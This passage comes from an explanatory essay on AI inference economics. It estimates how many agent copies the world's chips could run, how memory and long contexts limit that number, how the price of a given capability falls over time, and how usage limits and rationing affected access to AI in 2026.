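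Together those copies would write about 670 million tokens a second, over 100 times as many as the 570,000 copies above. The forecast assumes a much larger fleet, chips designed for inference and large gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to the forecast, its estimates of how compute gets used depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress than its estimates of chip production do. It is therefore a poor test of whether today's models can run in such numbers, but it illustrates that a small share of a very large fleet could still run many copies of a model.

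### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts only arithmetic. To generate each token, a chip must also move the model's parameters from memory to the processor, which often takes much longer than the arithmetic.

Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 8,000-token requests and 1,000-token replies. If the rack serves one user, it takes about 870 milliseconds to move the data and 1.5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving several users together is more efficient because the chips can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. Moving the data and doing the arithmetic take equally long when about 870 users share the rack.

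The copies in the formula are therefore cheap only if hundreds of them run at the same time. A developer that ran a single copy as fast as possible would waste most of a rack's capacity. Even with many users, hardware falls short of its specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real tests and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

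Many recent models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. If N is the number of parameters used per token, the result of 3D tokens still holds, because the compute for training and for running the model falls in the same proportion. The memory problem gets worse, though. Kimi K2.6 needs much less arithmetic than a dense model of its size, but all 500 gigabytes still have to be in memory.

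Each copy also needs its own memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. For Kimi K2.6, these take up about 0.28 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and about 9.2 gigabytes for 262,000 tokens, a realistic length for an agent in the middle of a long task. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, the successor to the GB200, has room for roughly 72,000 of the short contexts but only 2,200 of the long ones, or about 30 per chip.

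Longer contexts reduce the world's total output just as sharply. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write per second with Kimi K2.6:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

These figures assume that the model processes each request from the beginning, but real agents mostly reread text that the system has already stored. Such text makes up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing stored text avoids most of the computation, but it takes up memory, which is already scarce.

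Long reasoning adds to the computation too. A model that writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer takes ten times as much computation to produce that answer. Here is how some of these omissions would affect the 570,000 copies, taking each one separately:

| Change to the calculation | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 570,000 |
| Chips are half as efficient as they were in training | 285,000 |
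| The developer keeps two-thirds of the cluster for research | 190,000 |
| The model reads eight new tokens for each one it writes | 63,000 |
| The model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer | 57,000 |

The sizes of these changes are illustrative, but their effects multiply. A developer that held back two-thirds of its cluster, ran the model on the rest at half efficiency and had it read eight tokens for each one it wrote could run only about 10,600 copies. That is still a large number for a model that may have cost a billion dollars to train.

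Idle time is harder to estimate. Demand falls at night, and developers need spare capacity for busy hours. Agents also wait for other programs and for people. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that most of a typical session consists of waiting for the user's next command. A processor can serve other agents in the meantime, but the waiting agent's context must either stay in fast memory, where it takes up space, or move to slower storage and be loaded back later.

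### How many agents could the world's chips run?

Since memory is so often the limit, Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026 starts from memory instead of training compute. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the method:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many GB300 chips, or their equivalent, that memory could supply.
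3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

The hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. It could run about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats 1.9 billion as the upper bound.

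Hardware tests suggest that the large difference comes from how many agents each chip can run. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and chips, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 chip could run 57.5 agents at once in the first results. If each chip runs 57.5 DeepSeek agents, 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million chips. The same chips would then run only one to five frontier agents each.

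The fivefold range for frontier models probably comes mostly from that last number. Outsiders can test open models on their own hardware, but they don't know how large the closed models are or how efficiently their developers run them. Epoch AI also used the hourly cost of an agent's work, which gives a rough estimate of how much hardware the agent occupies.

The revenue figures also support this. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the number of chips were the only uncertainty, revenue would vary fivefold as well. It varies only twofold, so agents at the low end of the range probably use more hardware and cost more.

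The first of two rough checks on the estimate uses Epoch AI's work on Kimi K2.6. If each agent writes 35 tokens a second and has a context of 128,000 tokens, the 500 million tokens a second in the table above would support about 14 million agents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4x a year, which would support about 165 million agents by the end of 2027. That is near the top of the estimated range, as one might expect, since Kimi K2.6 is probably cheaper to run than the best closed models.

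The second check is a simple calculation. It assumes that the world's stock of AI chips grows from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 125 million at the end of 2027, and that a frontier model uses a trillion parameters for each token. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips could then run about 5 billion copies at 10 tokens a second each. Epoch AI's estimate is 29 to 150 times lower. Some of the gap comes from agents that write faster than 10 tokens a second, and most of the rest comes from memory and long contexts, which the calculation ignores.

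Even at 33 million agents, each one would cost far less than a bomber. The nine companies that TrendForce tracks are on course for about $2.9 trillion in capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027. If all of it went into running frontier agents, that would be $17,000 to $89,000 per agent. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the companies also build things other than AI data centres, and other buyers get some of the chips.

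Not all the memory that manufacturers ship by the end of 2027 will be running agents by then. Li and Bye note that slow construction of data centres could delay its use. In the Artificial Analysis test, a megawatt supported 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, so 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts, compared with about 22 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Developers will also use much of the new hardware for training and experiments.

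Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity to run agents on all the AI chips sold grew 4.6x, while the chips' total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x for the 4.6x figure.

The measure behind that figure estimates how many requests a chip can handle when each one has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. It accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Most of the growth came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. They supplied 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the finding. One GB300 counts as much as eight H200s. Epoch AI separately estimates that the total memory speed of the AI chips shipped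 has grown 4.0x to 4.5x a year, so faster memory explains much of the difference.

The index describes what hardware should be able to do. In a test with the newer model Kimi K3, GB300 chips produced only about half the predicted output. But in the Artificial Analysis test, the GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as the H200, far more than the index's factor of eight. This is probably because a large model fills most of the memory in a small H200 server, leaving little room for agents' contexts. A new chip's advantage in running agents therefore depends a lot on the model.

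Growth at 4.6x a year probably won't last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should run about 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300, a much smaller gain than the GB300 made over the H200. Still, if spending on chips stopped growing, developers could for a while increase the number of agents faster than their computing power.

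### What is a running copy worth?

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Li and Bye therefore calculate that 33 to 171 million frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. An agent may also do much more work in an hour than a person does.

But an hour of an agent's work can be worth much less than an hour of an employee's. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

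Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 15. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Human time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | none |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 39 minutes |

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time is worthless here, even if it is free to run. A modest improvement in reliability can add more value than doubling the number of agents. That improvement comes from training better models, so running many copies of a cheap model is a poor substitute for progress at the frontier.

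A shortage of people to check the work could also limit the number of agents before a shortage of chips does. If each of 100 million agents finished one such task an hour, day and night, checking everything would take 75 million people working eight hours a day. Agents are much more useful where a computer can check the work, for example by running tests on software. Otherwise, people will have to accept a large share of the work unchecked or let other AI systems check it. Copies of one model aren't ideal for that, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

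01.me sets a stricter standard for digital employees. A digital employee should take a rough request, plan the steps, solve problems or ask for help, and carry on until the job is done. Coding agents can already work for hours without a person, but by this standard there are fewer digital employees than agents that chips can run.

Running many copies of a model helps most when a job divides into independent pieces. A million agents can answer a million customers, but they can't finish one research project a million times faster, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that progress may stay limited even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

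### Why robots don't multiply in the same way

A developer can copy the model that controls a robot as easily as any other model, but each robot also needs its own arms, motors, sensors and battery. A robot's price can fall as factories gain experience, but not below the cost of its parts and labour.

Chips, like robots, have to be made in factories. But one chip can serve dozens of agents by switching between them many times a second, while a robot can only be in one place. Better software can also double the number of agents that existing chips run. It might make a robot work faster, but it can't increase the number of robots.

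Suppose a company develops a robot that could fill 10 million jobs, one robot per job. Its factories make 500,000 robots in the first year and increase production by 50% every year after that. If none of the robots wear out, the company will need almost six years to make 10 million. If the jobs needed only a computer, the company could begin as soon as it had rented enough chips, many of which would already exist.

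Robots that helped build more robot factories could shorten the wait. They would still need metal, electricity and somewhere to work, and fixing a faulty design would mean repairing millions of machines instead of replacing a file. In forecasts that treat physical and office work alike, as GATE mostly does, physical work probably changes too soon.

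## Will the best systems be cheap enough to use widely?

Within one to three years, most paying users will probably be able to afford systems as capable as today's best. By then the best systems will do more, and may cost more to run. The price of a given capability falls quickly once a model has it, but new frontier models tend to use more computation per task than the ones they replace.

### Three prices

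People who say that AI is getting cheaper and people who say that it is getting more expensive are often talking about different prices:

- The token price is what a developer charges for a million tokens.
- The price of a fixed capability is the least anyone has to pay for work of a given standard, whichever model does it.
- The frontier task price is the cost of having the best current model complete a task near the limit of its ability.

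Suppose the best model in year 1 can fix a bug. In year 2 a new best model can rewrite the whole program, and a new small model can fix the bug.

| Model and task | Token price | Tokens used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: best model fixes a bug | $10 per million | 100,000 | $1.00 |
| Year 2: small model fixes the same bug | $2 per million | 50,000 | $0.10 |
| Year 2: new best model rewrites the program | $5 per million | 2 million | $10.00 |

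The best model's price per token has halved, and the price of using AI to fix a bug has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but the price of a frontier task has risen tenfold.

A model with a higher price per token can also cost less to use for the same result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell roughly 3x. Each GPT-5.2 token therefore cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

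List prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to run, even for models on sale at the same time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and compared them in pairs. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more to run across all the tasks, which implies that it used about five and a half times as many tokens.

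### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Epoch AI measured how quickly the token price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40x a year. For other scores, the rate ranged from 9x to 900x a year, and the fastest falls were recent, so they may not last. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years.

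Neither calculation counts how many tokens a model needs for an answer, so both make reasoning models look cheaper than they are. Epoch AI has since acknowledged this weakness in its series and says the series is probably also unusually sensitive to models tuned for the benchmarks.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its token price at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7 a year, but it is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval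 runs from a rise in cost to a fall by a factor of 32.

Some of the fall in prices came from thinner profit margins, which can't keep shrinking. Many companies compete to run open models, so those models sell for close to what they cost to serve. Their prices for a given benchmark score fell about 4.6x a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3x a year to better algorithms.

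In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published estimates of how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found the cheapest model that could reach each score, counting all the tokens it used. The cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13x a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports one of their examples, in which OpenAI's o3 answered science questions at an average cost of $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 a question.

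The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new. It drops by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches the score and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. This is possibly because the first developer to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, the cost of producing the answers may be falling more slowly than their price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

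*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in token prices. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to compare the prices of equally capable models from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the estimated fall came in 2025.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
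|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token-price series | Token price of reaching a benchmark score | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score | about 5x to 10x |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of the cheapest way to reach a score | 13x |
| Zhu | Typical token price at a given capability | 1.7x |

Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, while the other estimates follow the cheapest ones. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the lowest token price among Zhu's more capable models also fell only 37% to 57% a year. The studies cover different periods, and token prices don't reflect any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

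Zhu also shows that the price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price, so a company that keeps using the same model, perhaps because it has built and tested its software around it, saves very little.

### Why the best answers cost more

Models can get better results by using more computation as they work, either reasoning for longer or trying several times and keeping the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts and a computer can check the results, ten attempts will produce a solution 97% of the time, at ten times the cost of one.

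*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on real software bugs. Working from the original report of one bug, the agent succeeded 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% of the time with a lot. If failures were easy to detect, an agent that reasoned little would need about two attempts on average, so longer reasoning would save money as long as it cost less than about twice as much per attempt. The agent also did better when researchers described the same bug in a more structured way, fixing it 99.6% of the time.

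Developers can also have several agents work on one job. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, found that coordinating several agents made each task 1.7 to 4 times as expensive, depending on the group of models. Without coordination, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task at October 2026 list prices, at least 150 times as much as a GLM model from Z.ai, which cost at most $0.055. Astra may still be the better choice if a wrong answer costs the user hundreds of dollars, but hardly anyone would pay that much for a routine query.

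In an extreme case in 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles used as a test.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3x to 18x a year on their three benchmarks. The exact rates are uncertain because they had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. About half of the measured progress on the science benchmark came with higher spending per test. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models there without making them more expensive to run.

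These figures describe the frontier. Zhu tried to find out whether completed tasks were getting cheaper across the market, but withdrew the August 2026 result in a November revision. The estimate changes direction depending on how many months the calculation compares at a time:

| Months compared at a time | Period covered | Change in price per task, per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | April 2025–July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
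| 7 | September 2025–July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 | March–July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A longer window needs more data before its first result, so the rows also cover different periods. Every interval includes both a rise and a fall. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured the models' token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data therefore don't show whether the typical completed task became cheaper or more expensive.

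### Are agents cheaper than people?

METR's time horizons leave out what the models cost to run. Ord argues that the hourly cost of the best agents may be rising towards or even past human wages. He calculates this by dividing the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need to do it. If the length of the tasks agents can complete triples each year and the cost per task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task instead rises fivefold each year, an agent that starts at $10 an hour will cost about $130 an hour after five years.

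Agents can cost more to run without becoming less competitive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now take on larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. Rising costs are more worrying if a model does better only because it uses more computation on a job of the same size. Redwood Research thinks such extra computation probably doesn't account for most recent progress.

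Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that high running costs are temporary. Ord's cost comparison used models that were state of the art when they came out, so it didn't show how much cheaper the same work became later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning gets shorter and hardware improves. If building a complicated web interface cost $50,000 when AI could first do it, the faster rate would bring the cost down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would be $2,000 after two years.

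Epoch AI doesn't expect costs to fall without limit, because models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers train them.

I think Epoch AI is right about any particular job, because someone who wants to automate a fixed task can wait for the price to fall. But Ord has a point about staying at the frontier, since a company that always needs the best model to keep up with its rivals has to pay the frontier price every year.

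Bills from heavy users give a rough idea of current hourly costs. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Steinberger, whose 100 coding agents cost $1.3 million a month, or $13,000 each. An optimised setup would cost about $3,000 per agent. If the agents ran day and night, each would cost $18 an hour, or $4 when optimised. If they ran only for an employee's working hours, each would cost $78 an hour, or $18 when optimised.

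OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of a full-time researcher at about $330,000 a year, or roughly $1,300 per working day. By that measure, the median researcher's agents cost nearly half as much as the researcher, and the heaviest users' agents cost more than five times as much.

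These numbers also imply that an hour of agent time cost at least about $38. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day per researcher. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. OpenAI pays less because list prices include its profit margin, which Epoch AI guesses is about half.

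Even at $38 an hour, an agent costs about a quarter as much as a researcher on $330,000 a year, not counting failed attempts and the time people spend supervising. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Spending on agents at OpenAI has grown fast. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart of median daily use as showing about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that researchers' spending has recently doubled roughly every month. If that continued for a year, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day, so growth has to slow soon. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own tokens, so their use is a poor guide to what other people would buy.

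### Shortages and usage limits in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared demand for tokens with the number that the newest Nvidia chips could produce. Google's traffic was growing about 10x a year, and an outside estimate put growth across all providers at about the same rate. The supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4x a year. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply.

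To estimate how large demand could become, Epoch AI looked at some of the most intensive users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which suggests that models generated about 1 million tokens a day for each employee. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it this much, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For agents with very long contexts, the chips could generate only about 500 million tokens a second.

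The comparison is rough because outsiders don't know which models process these tokens. A smaller, more efficient model can reduce demand for a large one, but it can also make new uses worthwhile.

Customers had noticed shortages by then. In late March, some subscribers to Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic made allowances run out faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate plans.

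Flat-rate plans work badly for AI because heavy users are expensive to serve. Someone who uses AI ten times as much needs about ten times the computing, whereas someone who sends ten times as many emails costs an email provider little more. Heim said companies preferred limiting usage to raising prices, so that everyone could still try the product.

Anthropic also had reason to risk a shortage. It has to order compute before it knows how many customers it will have, and Dario Amodei has warned that buying too much could bankrupt the company. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that he would rather lose some customers for a while. When Anthropic limited usage at busy times, OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits.

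Even so, the prices of many models fell during the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic announced cuts too. Some customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models. The trading firm Citadel Securities described a growing split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy companies could afford, and the everyday AI that other companies used. Prices for ordinary systems can therefore fall even while the best ones are in short supply.

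### Who goes without?

Usage limits affect the heaviest users first, while high prices mainly exclude people whose work earns little money, even if AI would help them a lot.

Suppose an agent charges $40 for a job that would take a person an hour. A company saves money by using the agent in place of an engineer paid $100 an hour, but not in place of an office worker paid $15. Because AI companies generally charge similar prices worldwide, workers in poorer countries and low-paid occupations will often be the last to get agents that are worth their cost. Students and charities may have valuable uses for the best models but no revenue to pay for them.

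High costs can limit independent testing of AI models. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, costs thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues warn that academic groups may be unable to afford such tests. Private firms now do much of the testing, but they publish only some of their data. As models become more expensive to test, fewer people can check developers' claims about them.

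More hardware won't soon remove the need for rationing. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents if it were used for nothing else, which is at most about one for every 50 people in the world. Few people need an agent all day, so they can take turns, but a company that runs hundreds of agents around the clock leaves fewer for everyone else.

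Most everyday users would probably still get better AI each year, even if they couldn't afford the newest model. Epoch AI expects smaller models to take over many current uses, leaving the largest for work such as coding, where a better answer can justify a high price.

### How long does a new capability stay expensive?

The wait depends on how far the price is above what a user will pay, and on how fast it falls:

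years to wait = ln(price ÷ what the user will pay) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

| Yearly fall in price | Wait if the price is 10 times too high | Wait if it is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (Zhu) | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 5x (Epoch AI's slower rate) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10x (Epoch AI's faster rate) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13x (Emberson and Roodman) | 11 months | 1.8 years |

The lower three rows are more realistic for people who will switch to whichever model is cheapest. Zhu's rate is closer to what they would see if they chose a typical model instead, but it leaves out changes in token use.

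Cheaper successors can arrive quickly. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 matches its more powerful model, Fable 5.1, on many tasks. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Opus 5.5 costs less than the previous Opus model. It costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

Open models limit how long a developer can charge a premium, because other companies can run them and compete on price. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year. In October 2026 it found that the best open model for cybersecurity was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Both findings rely on benchmarks, so open models may be further behind in practical use.

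A new capability will therefore probably stay expensive for most users for six months to two years. Long agent tasks may take longer to become cheap, since they need a lot of scarce memory and small models may handle them less well.

A user whose budget never grows will still fall further behind. If the frontier task price rises by a factor of g each year, and a given capability gets cheaper by a factor of r each year after it appears, the capability that a fixed budget can buy improves at

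share of the frontier's pace = ln r ÷ (ln r + ln g)

If frontier costs rise 3x a year and a given capability gets 10x cheaper each year, a user with a fixed budget moves forward at 68% of the frontier's pace. After three years, they would be about a year further behind. If frontier costs rise 18x a year and a given capability gets only 5x cheaper, the user moves at 36% of the frontier's pace. On the science test that Gundlach and colleagues studied, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall, which is between these two cases.

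Cheaper computing won't make a model widely available if its developer withholds it for security reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and required even its own researchers to use it in more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI tracked. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so they had enough chips but couldn't use them for Astra under the previous conditions.

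Access can widen once the developer has better safeguards. A rival might also release an open model with the same capability, and then the original developer can no longer control who uses that capability.
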